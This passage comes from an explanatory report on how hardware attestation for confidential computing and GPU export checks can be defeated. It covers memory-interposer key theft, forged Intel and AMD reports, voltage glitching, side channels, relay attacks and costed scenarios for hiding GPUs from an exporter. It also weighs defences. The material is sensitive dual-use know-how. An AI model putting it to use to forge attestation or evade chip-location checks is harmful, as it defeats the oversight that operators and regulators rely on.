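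Someone watching the memory connection can exploit this without decrypting anything. Suppose a program keeps copying one of four known values, A, B, C or D, into the same place in memory. The watcher first sees it copy all four in order, and their encrypted forms are 91, 17, 64 and 38. If the watcher later sees 64, 64, 17, they can tell that the program has copied C, C, B.

In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues used this principle to recover a signing key. The signature scheme, ECDSA, needs a new secret number, k, for every signature. To calculate with k quickly, the signing program prepares a table of values and looks up one entry for each small piece of k. The researchers recorded the table's encrypted entries and matched them with the entries the program later used, which revealed k piece by piece.

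They needed to watch only one signature, because k and the private key d appear in the same equation:

k × s = h + r × d

The signature consists of r and s, and anyone can compute h, the hash of the signed text. The two sides of s × k = h + r × d have the same remainder after division by a fixed public number. Suppose that number is 23, with h = 14, r = 4, s = 13 and k = 5. Then s × k is 65, which leaves a remainder of 19, so 4 × d must leave 19 − 14 = 5. The private key d is 7, since 4 × 7 = 28 leaves 5. Without k, the equation has two unknowns and does not give d.

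Careful programmers write signing code whose running time does not depend on the key, but this does not protect the key from someone who can compare the values themselves. Chuang and colleagues extracted keys from such code in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, while it ran in a confidential virtual machine on an AMD processor.

### From one Intel key to any report

Intel's SGX and TDX each have a small protected program that signs reports with an attestation key. A third program certifies both attestation keys with a Provisioning Certification Key, which Intel certifies. Chuang and colleagues extracted this provisioning key, which let them create attestation keys outside any TEE, certify them, and sign any SGX or TDX report they liked.

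The researchers took the key from a machine with "UpToDate" status, Intel's highest level of trust. According to the Ritual essay, the attack took about 15 minutes, and they forged a TDX report with nonsensical measurements that still verified as UpToDate. A verifier that compared the measurements with reference values would have rejected that report, but the forger could have written the correct values just as easily.

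The attacker needs physical access and control of the machine's operating system. The researchers' equipment cost under $1,000 and could monitor only one memory channel, while Intel requires at least eight memory modules for these TEEs. They therefore had to steer the relevant data to the monitored module and control when the protected program ran. An owner has time to do this, but a technician with a few minutes alone in a server room would also need administrator access.

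The researchers tested fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 processors. Intel's announcement about the attack by Chuang and colleagues lists the fourth and fifth generations of Xeon Scalable and the newer Xeon 6. The Ritual essay points out that this covers every TDX-capable processor since the fourth generation.

The result on AMD was narrower. AMD had added ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading a confidential virtual machine's encrypted memory but cannot stop someone who taps the wires. The researchers used this gap to take the OpenSSL keys from a program inside the virtual machine. They did not describe taking the key that AMD's security processor uses to sign attestation reports. A timeline by the blog Unmitigated Risk credits TEE.fail with extracting attestation keys from both companies' TEEs, which goes further than the researchers' own account.

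Intel and AMD consider the attack out of scope. But in response to two earlier interposer attacks, Intel suggested that platform owners could show which machines they control by identifying the platform certificates they hold. A customer could then reject a report from a processor that no trusted owner had claimed.

### Demonstrations on blockchain and AI services

Chuang and colleagues tried their forged reports on services that promise users protection from the machine's operator. BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, uses TDX to keep operators from seeing or exploiting users' transactions. The researchers showed that a malicious operator could extract BuilderNet's configuration secrets and trade ahead of users without detection. BuilderNet handles millions of dollars a month, but the researchers attacked a non-production copy, according to the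 Ritual essay.

The demonstration closest to AI targeted two applications built with dstack, a toolkit from the company Phala for running software inside TDX. One hosts programming notebooks, and the other provides a chat interface to a language model. The researchers combined a forged Intel report with a GPU report from a different computer, which let both applications pass Nvidia's attestation while running without TEE protection.

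The researchers used a different method against Secret Network, a blockchain with a market value of $57 million that runs confidential contracts. Its validators, the machines that process contracts, all hold the same master key inside SGX. The researchers could have joined the network with a forged report, but they instead watched memory traffic to take a private key from one validator's protected program, then used that key to obtain the master key. Better protection for Intel's own attestation programs would not have prevented this, because the same weakness also exposes the secrets of ordinary programs.

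The Ritual essay also describes a test of Automata's software, which checks Intel reports on blockchains. The software accepted a forged report on a test network. Several projects rely on it, and any that admit machines on its result alone would admit the forger's machine too.

### What TEE.fail did not take

TEE.fail extracted an Intel provisioning key but no GPU keys. The provisioning key belongs to Intel's certificate chain, so an attacker cannot use it to sign an Nvidia report or make one H100 look like another. However, the data a customer sends to a system that combines the host processor with a GPU is still exposed.

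News coverage tended to blur this distinction. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* describes the attack as defeating the protections of Nvidia's confidential computing. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers' more exact statement that stolen attestation keys let attackers run AI workloads without any TEE protection. Both descriptions are fair for a customer, who needs the whole system to be secure, but neither means that anyone has forged an H100's signature.

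An exporter who only wants to know which GPU responded can ignore the host's report, so a stolen Intel key does not affect that check. The key matters if the owner has agreed to run only approved software and to prove it through the host's attestation. With a key taken from the host, the owner could report the approved software while running something else.

### WireTap, Battering RAM and BadRAM

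The Georgia Tech and Purdue researchers had already attacked an older type of memory, DDR4, in WireTap. They extracted an SGX attestation key using an interposer that only reads memory traffic, which they built from second-hand electronics for less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. According to the Ritual essay, the extraction took under 45 minutes. The team demonstrated WireTap against four blockchain networks and used a forged report to join Secret Network's test network. They advised such networks to require more than a valid report before trusting a new machine.

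In Battering RAM, the interposer interferes with memory traffic instead of just recording it. While the machine runs, it makes two addresses lead to the same piece of physical memory (aliasing). An attacker can then reach protected data through an address that the processor does not protect. According to Intel's response, this let the researchers read and write SGX-protected memory, an ability they could use against SGX attestation keys. KU Leuven, where part of the team works, says the hardware costs under 50 euros. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* states that the attack can expose or alter the contents of a confidential virtual machine on AMD processors, and again rules out a mitigation.

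BadRAM, an earlier attack by some of the same researchers, creates aliases without an interposer. Each memory module stores a record of its size and properties. If someone changes the record so that the module appears to have twice its real capacity, the extra addresses point to memory already in use. The researchers used this on AMD processors to make an altered virtual machine pass attestation. The processor itself signed the false report, so they did not have to steal a key.

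AMD treated BadRAM differently from the interposer attacks. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* provides updated firmware for third- and fourth-generation EPYC server processors and recommends memory modules that lock the record. It says an attacker needs physical access, administrator access to a machine whose modules do not lock the record, or control over updates to the start-up firmware. AMD may have issued the fix because BadRAM can be carried out through software, which brings it closer to AMD's threat model.

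Battering RAM can get past a start-up check for memory aliases because its interposer starts redirecting addresses only after the check.

### Attacks on AMD that need only software

Microcode is replaceable code inside a processor that controls how it carries out instructions. AMD's processors are meant to load only microcode that AMD has signed, but their signature check was weak, so someone with administrator access could load malicious microcode. A customer could then receive a valid report from a processor whose altered microcode no longer protected the virtual machine. The Hacker News reports that five Google researchers told AMD about the flaw in September 2024 and that it has a severity score of 7.2 out of 10.

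Ubuntu's *CVE-2024-56161* lists Zen 1 to Zen 5 as the affected designs and notes that the complete fix requires a BIOS update from the computer's manufacturer. AMD also updated the security firmware so that customers can confirm from the attestation report that the fix is in place. An "up to date" check therefore works as customers expect in this case.

AMD designed its attestation keys so that such updates can shut out an attacker who has stolen a key. Each processor has a secret root seed, and its start-up code hashes the seed repeatedly before passing the result to the firmware. Older firmware gets a value that has been hashed more times. Suppose an attacker steals the value for version 10 of the firmware. They can hash it again to get the values for versions 9 and below, but cannot reverse the hash to get the value for version 11. AMD can then release version 11, and customers can refuse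 reports from anything older. AMD's earlier designs had one fixed key per chip, so no update could shut out an attacker who had stolen it.

The arrangement depends on the root seed, which Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted from a third-generation EPYC processor using only software. They first used a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021 to run their own code on the security processor under old firmware. The chip blocked later software from reading the fuses that hold the seed but not from writing to them, and they used this write access to work out the seed. With the seed, they could forge a report for any firmware version, including versions AMD had not yet released.

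AMD replied in April 2026 that it saw no need to act on the seed extraction, because the attacker must first exploit an older, already disclosed flaw. This is a weak answer for anyone who relies on these processors, because the older flaw is in start-up code that nobody can change after manufacture. AMD had responded to that flaw by raising the firmware's version number, so that code running under old firmware could not derive the newer keys. The stolen seed defeats that fix. So far, the damage has been shown on only one generation of processors. Shen and Qin found that Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors have an extra firmware check that blocks the first step of the attack.

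Fabricked, the attack on AMD's memory routing mentioned earlier and presented in 2026, also needs only software. Tom's Hardware reports that it worked every time, without physical access or any code running in the victim's virtual machine. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* describes a related problem, in which a malicious hypervisor makes the security processor read out-of-date data from memory. Physical security doesn't stop attacks like these, because the operator's own administrators can carry them out remotely.

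| Attack | What it can falsify | Access needed | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | Any SGX or TDX report, with the stolen Intel key | Interposer and control of the operating system | No patch for existing processors |
| WireTap | Any SGX report, with the stolen Intel key | Interposer on DDR4 memory | No patch |
| Battering RAM | SGX reports, if the attacker takes a key; the state of an AMD virtual machine | Interposer on DDR4 memory | Optional integrity checks on newer Intel processors; no mitigation from AMD |
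| BadRAM | The state of an AMD virtual machine | Access to a memory module, or software access in some cases | Firmware update and locked modules |
| Microcode-signature flaw | The state of an AMD processor | Administrator access | Microcode, firmware and BIOS updates |
| Root seed extraction | Any report from the affected AMD processor, at any firmware version | Administrator access | No action planned by AMD |

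### Why revocation and "UpToDate" did not help

Intel's UpToDate label shows that a machine's updates are current, but not whether someone has copied its key. When a flaw has a patch, the manufacturer can mark unpatched machines as out of date, and verifiers can reject them. Intel cannot patch the memory encryption weakness that WireTap and TEE.fail exploit, so a machine can have every available update and still be vulnerable. Once an attacker has the machine's provisioning key, forged reports get the same label as real ones.

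The manufacturer can revoke a stolen key only if it knows which key was stolen. An interposer that reads memory traffic leaves no trace in the processor's reports, and if someone who has stolen a key signs reports with plausible measurements, a verifier has no reason to reject them. A service that kept careful records might notice the same processor apparently working in two places, but a standard certificate check would not detect this.

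Intel could in principle revoke every vulnerable processor, but that would also cut off honest owners of every TDX-capable Xeon from the fourth generation onwards. Intel has less reason to do so because it considers the attacks out of scope.

Replacing the stolen identity is more practical. The Ritual essay describes Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which a data-centre operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor. A factory reset gives the processor a new identifier, which invalidates endorsements of the old one. Verifiers that require a current endorsement will then reject reports forged under the old identity. But the software for this was not available when the essay was published, and AMD had announced nothing equivalent.

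A reset would help an honest data centre that suspected a visitor of tampering with a server, but it would do little against a dishonest owner, who could reattach the interposer and extract the new key.

### What better memory encryption would change

Randomised encryption would remove the pattern that WireTap and TEE.fail depend on. In the example with four values, C might appear as 64, then 05, then 82, so a watcher could not tell that the program had used the same value three times. The watcher could still see which addresses the program used, which is sometimes enough to reveal a secret.

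Intel's original SGX for personal computers worked this way, using an encryption input that changed with every write. According to *TEE Anchor*, this is why it resists the interposer attacks. Chuang and colleagues write that Intel dropped this design on servers to raise protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. A server running large AI models needs the larger amount.

To detect altered memory, a processor with integrity protection stores a short check value with each block of data and rejects the block if the value does not match when it reads the data back. Intel says its version provides additional protection against aliasing attacks such as Battering RAM, and offers it on fifth-generation Xeon and on Xeon 6 processors with performance cores. The third-generation machines that the researchers attacked do not have it. This kind of check would not stop WireTap or TEE.fail, because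 their interposers only read memory traffic and change nothing in memory. A check value alone also does not stop an attacker from putting back an old block together with its old check value. To prevent that, the processor must also keep track of the latest version of each block.

A server that resisted all the interposer attacks would need randomised encryption and integrity checks that detect old data, and would probably run more slowly. *TEE Anchor* describes waiting for such hardware as unrealistic as of 2026, and notes that Intel dropped the personal-computer version of SGX partly for performance reasons. Neither protection would stop Shen and Qin's attack, because they took AMD's root seed from the processor's fuses, not from its memory.

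## The equipment needed to take a key out of a chip

Shen and Qin obtained AMD's root seed using only software. An interposer on the host's memory cannot reach an H100's device identity key, so an attacker who cannot find a software flaw in the GPU has to attack the chip itself. The attacker can measure the power the chip draws while it uses the key, cause an error they can exploit by briefly disturbing the voltage or clock or by using a laser, or open the package and examine the circuits.

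Certification laboratories try the same methods on smartcards. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a guide from the EU's cybersecurity agency, sorts the tools by purchase price. "Standard" tools cost up to €10,000, "specialised" tools between €10,000 and €200,000, and "bespoke" tools more. These prices are for one machine, so an attack that needs several will cost more, and one that uses a rented machine may cost less. Published estimates can be far too high. Chuang and colleagues built a memory interposer for under $1,000, after earlier work had put the cost of one at about $170,000.

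### Measuring power and electromagnetic emissions

The power a chip draws depends slightly on the numbers it is handling. Suppose a chip adds a secret number from 0 to 3 to each input and keeps the remainder after dividing by 4. It also draws one extra unit of current for every 1 in the binary form of the result. An attacker sends the inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3 and measures 1, 1, 2 and 0 extra units.

If the secret were 0, the results would be 0, 1, 2 and 3, or 00, 01, 10 and 11 in binary, and the readings would be 0, 1, 1 and 2. If the secret were 1, the results would be 1, 2, 3 and 0, and the readings would be 1, 1, 2 and 0, which is what the attacker measured. Secrets of 2 and 3 would give different readings, so the secret is 1.

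The readings are very noisy, so the attacker takes many of them and uses statistics to find the guess that fits best. The attacker guesses the key one small piece at a time.

ENISA describes power measurements as needing little more than a digital oscilloscope and a resistor. It lists a basic oscilloscope as standard equipment, and lists a high-end oscilloscope or a workstation for recording electromagnetic signals as specialised. The measurements usually don't damage the chip. Electromagnetic readings can be taken from one small area of the chip, and they may reveal the key even if the chip is protected against power measurements.

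Extracting a key takes more skill than the price of the equipment suggests. In Thiebeauld's (2015) example of extracting an encryption key from a secure element, a small chip made to protect keys, an expert needs up to a month to develop the attack. A less skilled person can then repeat it in under a day.

The owner of an H100 could request as many attestation reports as they liked and take measurements while the GPU signed each one, to try to recover the attestation key. With a copy of the key, the owner could answer an exporter's attestation requests as if they were the GPU, at least until the exporter required firmware that gives the GPU a new key. The owner would have to separate the signal of a small security processor from the other activity on a large chip, and the processor may have protections that nobody outside Nvidia has described.

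### Disturbing the voltage

A chip works reliably only within a certain range of voltages and clock speeds. If its voltage drops for a moment, it may skip an instruction or get the result of a test wrong. In voltage glitching, an attacker times the drop to make the chip skip a security check. ENISA lists a voltage glitching workstation as standard equipment and notes that the attack avoids physical damage to the chip. A failed attempt often crashes the chip, so the attacker can restart it and try again.

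Buhren and Krachenfels (2021), in *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, used this method on the security processor inside AMD's server chips. When that processor starts, its read-only code loads a public key, compares the key's hash with a stored value, and then uses the key to check the signatures on all later firmware. The researchers replaced the key with their own and lowered the voltage during the comparison. When this worked, the processor accepted their key and ran their firmware.

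One attack on AMD server processors required a microcontroller that cost about $30, a programming device that cost about $12, and a server to attack. Each attempt took about three seconds, so roughly 1,100 fit in an hour. The attacker first had to find the right timing for each processor, but the attack then ran automatically. It worked on all three generations that supported confidential virtual machines at the time, Zen 1 to Zen 3.

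Once their code was running, Buhren and Krachenfels could extract the keys that AMD processors use to sign attestation reports. On processors with AMD's newer versioned keys, they extracted the seeds, which let them derive a valid key for any firmware version. Someone with these keys can forge a report without touching the machine the customer is using. AMD acknowledged the findings but did not comment on them officially. Nobody can update the read-only code in a processor AMD has already sold.

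In *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*, Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021) attacked Nvidia's Tegra X2, a chip that combines a processor and a small GPU and has been used in Tesla's Autopilot and Mercedes infotainment systems. The chip contains a hidden start-up program that Nvidia uses for testing and disables with fuses before sale. The researchers turned the program back on with a voltage glitch. They could then run their own code with the highest privileges, copy the chip's read-only code and extract the keys that decrypt later firmware.

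Nvidia repeated the experiments and confirmed that the Tegra X2 and earlier Tegra chips were vulnerable. It said that all newer Tegra chips had countermeasures. Bittner and colleagues point out that makers of smartcards had studied and countered such attacks around 2000, some 20 years earlier. Several groups had already used glitches against the Tegra X1, the chip in the Nintendo Switch games console.

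An H100 also starts from read-only code that checks signatures, so a similar attack on it is conceivable. The AMD case makes it hard to argue that the cost of the equipment keeps server chips safe. But neither the AMD case nor the Tegra X2 case shows that a glitch would work on an H100. Nvidia's statement about countermeasures covers Tegra chips, not its data-centre GPUs. The keys taken from the Tegra X2 were used to decrypt firmware, not to prove a chip's identity.

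The H100's design might also make the attack harder. On boards with the separate Microchip security chip, two chips check the first firmware, and an attacker might have to defeat both checks. Even then, running altered code on one of the GPU's other processors would not be enough to copy the device identity key if Gu and colleagues are right that only SEC2 can read it.

Large chips are difficult to attack because they have several separate power supplies, and an attacker has to find the one that feeds the security processor. Bittner and colleagues write that multiple supplies and high power consumption also make such chips harder to protect.

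### Laser fault injection

A laser can cause the same kinds of mistake in one small part of a chip. The attacker first has to expose the silicon so that the light can reach it. They then vary the beam's position, timing, width and energy to find a pulse that has a useful effect. ENISA lists a high-end laser workstation as specialised equipment and simple light sources as standard.

In the guide's basic example, a moderately skilled attacker takes between a week and a month to set up a laser attack that bypasses a check on a poorly protected chip. Repeating the attack on another copy of the chip takes less than a week, because the attacker already knows where to aim the laser and when to fire it.

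A better-protected chip may have sensors that detect light, unusual voltages or temperature changes. The attacker then has to disconnect a sensor or find a gap in its coverage. Some products permanently disable themselves when they detect an attack, so finding a weak spot can use up many chips. This would be a bigger problem with GPUs than with smartcards, because GPUs cost more.

### Opening the package and probing the circuits

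An attacker with the right laboratory can examine or change a chip's circuits directly. A scanning electron microscope shows details too small to see with light. A focused ion beam removes or adds tiny amounts of material, so the attacker can cut a wire inside the chip or add one. According to ENISA, attackers can use such tools to read internal signals, disconnect sensors and, in some types of memory, read the stored bits. Careful programming often doesn't help, because the attack bypasses the software.

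Basic electron microscopes and ion-beam machines count as specialised equipment, and high-end ones cost more than €200,000 each. An attacker would probably need the high-end machines because the circuits in a recent GPU are so small. They would also need someone who can use the machines, and ENISA notes that people often hire the operator and machine together. Some universities also have this equipment.

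The attacker may destroy the chip before reaching the key. In some packages, tracing several hundred connections alone takes more than a week. ENISA's guide puts two chips glued together, where one needs the other to work, in its highest category of effort. An H100 might belong there because it shares a package with its memory, but an attacker who only wants to read a fused key may not need the memory to work. The guide puts ordinary packages in the lowest category if the attacker can work from the more accessible side.

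Gu and colleagues think that trying to extract a key would probably ruin a modern GPU. The earlier attacks on Nvidia GPUs that they list include electromagnetic side channels, cache side channels, weak separation between users who share a GPU, and code injection, but no extraction of a device identity key. The listed attacks typically need access to a GPU that the victim is also using. The list doesn't rule out that someone has extracted a key, because a smuggler or an intelligence agency that had done so would have good reason to keep the extraction secret.

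*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel) proposes identifying a GPU by its physical characteristics rather than by a key, because someone with physical access might be able to extract the key.

### Scoring an attack

Certification laboratories combine these factors into a single score, called the attack potential. Under ENISA's guide, they score each attack in two phases. In the identification phase, someone develops the attack and shows that it works. In the exploitation phase, a different person follows their instructions to repeat it on another copy of the chip. Laboratories give points in both phases for time, skill, knowledge of the design, number of samples and equipment. They can also add points in the identification phase if developing the attack requires special samples, such as chips with protections switched off.

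This is how the guide scores its basic laser example:

| Factor | Developing the attack | Repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Under a month: 3 | Under a week: 4 |
| Skill | Proficient: 2 | Proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge of the design | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Samples | Fewer than 10: 0 | Fewer than 10: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | 8 | 10 |

The total is 18, which puts the chip in the "basic" band (16 to 20) if this is the easiest attack on it. A chip in this band resists only attackers with basic abilities. Scores of 21 to 24 are "enhanced-basic", 25 to 30 "moderate", and 31 or more "high". GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips, uses the same method and bands.

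The guide then scores the attack on the same chip in two harder packages. The attack scores 21 when a second package is stacked on top, and 24 when a second chip, which the first needs to work, is glued on. A difficult package therefore adds at most six points, and the hardest of the three examples is still well below "high".

Secrecy can add as much to the score. Thiebeauld's example scores 26 points, which is "moderate". Six of those points are for design information that the manufacturer guards closely. If that information leaked and everything else stayed the same, the score would fall to 20, or "basic". The secrecy of Nvidia's firmware would earn points in the same way, and one leak could remove them.

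Applying the scale to GPUs requires care because it gives no points for using up to nine samples. That is reasonable for smartcards that cost a few euros, but nine data-centre GPUs are a serious expense. An attacker might save money by practising on what ENISA calls a "sibling product", which has similar features but fewer protections. If Nvidia used the same security processor in a cheaper card, the attacker could develop most of the method on that card.

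The scale also counts an attack as impractical if it takes too long to be useful. For example, a week-long attack on a stolen bank card is useless if the bank blocks the card within days. This gives an exporter little protection, because the owner can keep a GPU for years without reporting anything wrong.

### One chip or 10,000 chips

Although each GPU has its own device identity key, an attack can still affect a whole class of chips. The same method may work on every chip, as with the AMD glitch, where the attacker has to repeat the work to get each key. Or every chip may contain the same secret, which the attacker needs to extract only once.

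Under ENISA's scoring, if the first phase of an attack reveals a master key shared by all the chips, the second phase gets no points, because the instructions can include the key. If the basic laser attack revealed such a key, it would score 8 instead of 18, which is too low for any rating.

The following example compares the costs for an owner who wants to hide GPUs from an exporter. The exporter checks every GPU against its sales records, so the owner needs a key for each one. All the figures are assumptions chosen for illustration:

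- A GPU costs $30,000.
- Developing any of the attacks costs $1 million in staff and equipment and ruins five GPUs, for a total of $1.15 million.
- If the owner has to open each GPU, every attempt costs $20,000 and takes one workstation a week. Half the attempts ruin the GPU before revealing the key. The other half leave it working.
- If a repeatable glitch works on every GPU, each one costs $500 in labour and survives.
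- If a software flaw exposes the key on every GPU, each one costs $10.

When the owner has to open the GPUs, extracting a key takes two attempts on average. The two attempts cost $40,000 in total, and the owner also loses one $30,000 GPU, so each key costs $70,000, not including development work.

| Method | Cost for 1 GPU | Cost for 10,000 GPUs | Average for each of the 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
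| Open every GPU | $1.22 million | $701 million | $70,115 |
| Glitch every GPU | $1.15 million | $6.15 million | $615 |
| Use one software flaw on all | $1.15 million | $1.25 million | $125 |

The choice of method hardly affects the cost of hiding one GPU, because nearly all the money goes on development. For 10,000 GPUs, opening them costs more than 500 times as much as using the software flaw. The owner would spend more than twice the price of each GPU to hide it, and would need 20,000 weeks of laboratory work, or about 400 workstations running for a year. The owner would also have to explain to the exporter why another 10,000 GPUs had stopped responding.

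The cost for opened GPUs depends heavily on the failure rate. If nine attempts in ten succeeded, each key would cost about $25,600 and the total would fall to about $257 million. That might be worth paying if the GPUs sold for much more in the other country, but it would still be about 200 times the cost of the software flaw.

An exporter concerned about large-scale smuggling should therefore worry most about flaws that can be exploited on every chip, even if they are hard to find. Such a flaw may not last, since Nvidia could fix it in firmware once somebody reported it. A flaw in the GPU's read-only code would last longer, because Nvidia could correct that code only in new chips.

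An attacker who wants to deceive a cloud customer that accepts any genuine GPU needs only one key, so the first column of costs applies.

### Equipment for each type of spoof

The prices in this table cover only equipment, not labour, the machine under attack or any chips the attacker destroys. None of the works discussed here reports anyone using the last four methods to copy an H100's key, so for GPUs those rows describe what the methods could do in principle.

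| Method | Equipment | Purchase price | What it could falsify | Risk to the chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay or relay a report, or forward a chip's replies | Ordinary computers and a network connection | No special equipment | State, identity or place, depending on the verifier's checks | None |
| Exploit a software flaw | A computer with administrator access | No special equipment | Identity and state of the affected chip | Usually low |
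| Watch memory traffic | Interposer and second-hand measuring equipment | Under $1,000 | The host processor's reports | Low |
| Glitch the voltage | Microcontroller or glitching workstation | About $42 in the AMD case; up to €10,000 for a workstation | Identity and state, if the glitch exposes a signing key | Low |
| Measure power or electromagnetic emissions | Oscilloscope, probes and signal-recording workstation | Up to €10,000 for basic tools; €10,000 to €200,000 for advanced ones | Identity and state, with a copied signing key | Usually none |
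| Inject faults with a laser | Laser workstation and tools to expose the silicon | €10,000 to €200,000 for each main tool | Identity and state, if the fault exposes a signing key | Moderate to high, depending on the package |
| Open the chip and probe its circuits | High-end electron microscope and focused ion beam | Over €200,000 for each machine | Identity and state, with a copied key; place, if the copy answers from the permitted site | High |

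## Passing off another machine's genuine report

To relay a report, an attacker needs only a network connection and a second machine with a genuine chip, which they can own or rent. They don't need a laboratory or a stolen key. Suppose a customer wants to use machine A, which its operator has altered to read customers' data. Machine B has a sound chip whose firmware has the correct measurement, 22.

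1. The customer sends machine A the nonce 91 and asks for a report.
2. Machine A forwards the request to machine B.
3. B's chip writes a report with nonce 91 and measurement 22, signs it, and returns it with its certificates.
4. Machine A forwards all of this to the customer unchanged.
5. The customer checks the certificates, the signature, the nonce and the measurement, and finds nothing wrong.
6. The customer sends the data to machine A, where the operator reads it.

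The nonce would stop a replay, because an old report contains an old nonce. But in a relay, machine B's chip signs the new nonce while the customer waits. The nonce shows that some chip signed the report after the customer asked for it, but not which machine the chip is in. A longer nonce would not help, because machine A never has to guess it.

The certificates would expose the substitution to an exporter who expects chip 0417, but not to a cloud customer who accepts any genuine chip.

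### The cuckoo attack

Parno (2008), in *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform*, named this problem the cuckoo attack, after the bird that replaces other birds' eggs with its own. He considered someone who wants to check a PC for malware before typing in a password. The PC has a TPM that can report which software is running, but malware on the PC forwards the user's request to a TPM in a machine that the attacker owns. The manufacturer's certificate shows that the answer came from a real TPM, but not that this TPM is inside the user's PC.

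Parno credits Garriss and colleagues, who studied public computer kiosks, with pointing out the danger earlier without naming it. He also mentions "mafia fraud", an older trick in which someone gets into a restricted area by passing messages between two honest parties.

Parno wrote the user's reasoning as six logical rules, such as "a TPM in a physically secure computer can be trusted". If the PC has malware, the rules imply both that the PC is trustworthy and that it is not. He traced the contradiction to the rule that a computer contains whatever TPM it claims to contain.

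Disconnecting the PC from the network would not have stopped the attack, because TPMs of that time were built to resist only software attacks. An attacker could extract the key from their own TPM and give it to the malware, which could then answer without a connection. A time limit on replies would also have failed, since those TPMs took half a second or more to sign.

Parno thought a dedicated socket wired straight to the TPM would be the safest remedy, but he doubted that manufacturers would agree on one. As a more practical option, he suggested printing a hash of the TPM's public key on the computer's case, for the user to copy into a trusted device. Alternatively, a third party could certify which TPM is in which computer, but it would need its own way of finding that out.

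### Putting a key in the signed data

A cloud customer cannot read a label on a server in someone else's building, but software in a confidential virtual machine can tie the report to a key. According to *Proof of Cloud*, a report from Intel's TDX has a 64-byte field that the virtual machine fills in. The software creates a new key pair, keeps the private key in protected memory, and puts a hash of the public key in this field. The customer then encrypts the data with that public key. Machine A can still forward B's report, but it cannot decrypt the customer's data.

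This works only if the customer also checks the software's measurements. Approved software puts its own key in the field. If B's software instead inserted any value it was sent, machine A could send it A's key, and the customer would encrypt the data for the wrong machine.

The same field can bind a report to one of several programs on a shared machine. *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* describes a system that includes a hash of each workload's description, so the customer can tell which workload the report covers.

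The timing of the report matters when the customer connects over TLS, the standard protocol for encrypted internet connections. The two ends first agree on encryption keys in an exchange called the handshake. Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* explains that a report generated during the handshake cannot be reliably tied to the encrypted connection that follows. It cites the researcher Sardar, who concluded that attestation should happen after the handshake, when the session key exists and the report can refer to it. Anjuna has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells confidential-computing software and says it already considers attestation after the handshake best practice.

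Binding a report to a connection does not protect a customer if someone has stolen the processor's signing key, because the thief can forge a report with any key in the field. The binding also covers only the processor.

### The borrowed Nvidia report

Chuang and colleagues needed a stolen Intel key to pass off another computer's Nvidia report as their own. In an uncompromised confidential virtual machine, the approved driver negotiates encryption keys with the GPU that will do the work, and approved software requests that GPU's report. The stolen key let the researchers forge the processor's report, so they could run their own software and present a GPU report from anywhere. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* explains that Nvidia's reports are not bound to a particular virtual machine, so an attacker can use a valid one from another machine.

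Deriving the GPU's nonce from the processor's report would not fix this, because machine A can send that nonce to the GPU in machine B, which will sign any nonce it receives. The GPU report would contain a number that belongs to the processor report, so the customer would learn that someone had requested the two reports for use together, but not that the two chips were connected.

None of the works discussed here describes an Nvidia fix specifically for borrowed reports, although Nertney and Gilson's talk mentioned relay and substitution between components. NVIDIA's (2025) release notes, published two months before TEE.fail, recommend regular attestation and explain that the driver refuses work until the GPU is marked as ready. This helps customers who might forget to run the check, but an operator running a modified driver could ignore this restriction.

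### Connecting the GPU to the processor with TDISP

The hardware remedy is the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), a standard for assigning a device to a confidential virtual machine over PCI Express, the connection between a processor and its expansion cards. Blackwell's direct encrypted connection, described earlier, uses this approach, and SPDM provides authentication and the encryption keys. Its software was still incomplete in early 2026.

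An operator could forward the SPDM messages to a GPU in another building, but would not learn the keys and so would see only encrypted data. The distant GPU would have to do the work, over a much slower connection. TDISP therefore removes the benefit of substituting a GPU, provided that the processor and virtual machine behave as specified.

TDISP alone would probably not have stopped Chuang and colleagues. It lets the virtual machine check the GPU, but a distant customer learns the result from the virtual machine, and trusts the virtual machine because of the processor's report. Someone who can forge that report can run unprotected software that falsely claims the check succeeded, and can still attach a genuine GPU report from another machine. To prevent this, the GPU's report would have to identify the virtual machine the GPU is connected to, in a way an impostor could not imitate.

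### Linking a virtual machine to a data centre

If customers knew that a processor was in a secure data centre, they would have less reason to fear that someone had stolen its key. *Proof of Cloud* proposes a method for showing this, called Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA). Most of the paper's authors work at Flashbots, the company behind BuilderNet. Chuang and colleagues tested their forged reports on BuilderNet, among other services.

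DCEA adds a second root of trust. Intel vouches for the processor, and the cloud provider vouches for a TPM in the same server. The main version is for a customer who rents a whole server and does not trust the people running its hypervisor:

1. When the server starts, Intel's Trusted Execution Technology measures the hypervisor and the virtual TPM, a program that acts as a TPM for virtual machines. The server's physical TPM records the results.
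2. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while the recorded measurements match the approved ones. The physical TPM, which has a certificate from the cloud provider, signs a hash of the public part of this key.
3. The confidential virtual machine puts a hash of the same public key in its Intel report.
4. The verifier requests a report from Intel's side and another from the virtual TPM, using nonces for both. It checks that they refer to the same key, agree about the virtual machine's software, and have valid certificates.

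The design is meant to stop a mix-and-match attack, the paper's term for an operator forwarding a virtual machine's TPM requests to a real data centre. Comparing measurements may not reveal such an attack, because two servers with the same software produce the same values.

The signing key makes the attack harder. Something on the data-centre server has to accept the forwarded requests and pass them to the virtual TPM. If the attacker alters the host software to do this, the software's measurements change after the next start, and the key stops working. This protection fails if the approved software can already pass on such requests.

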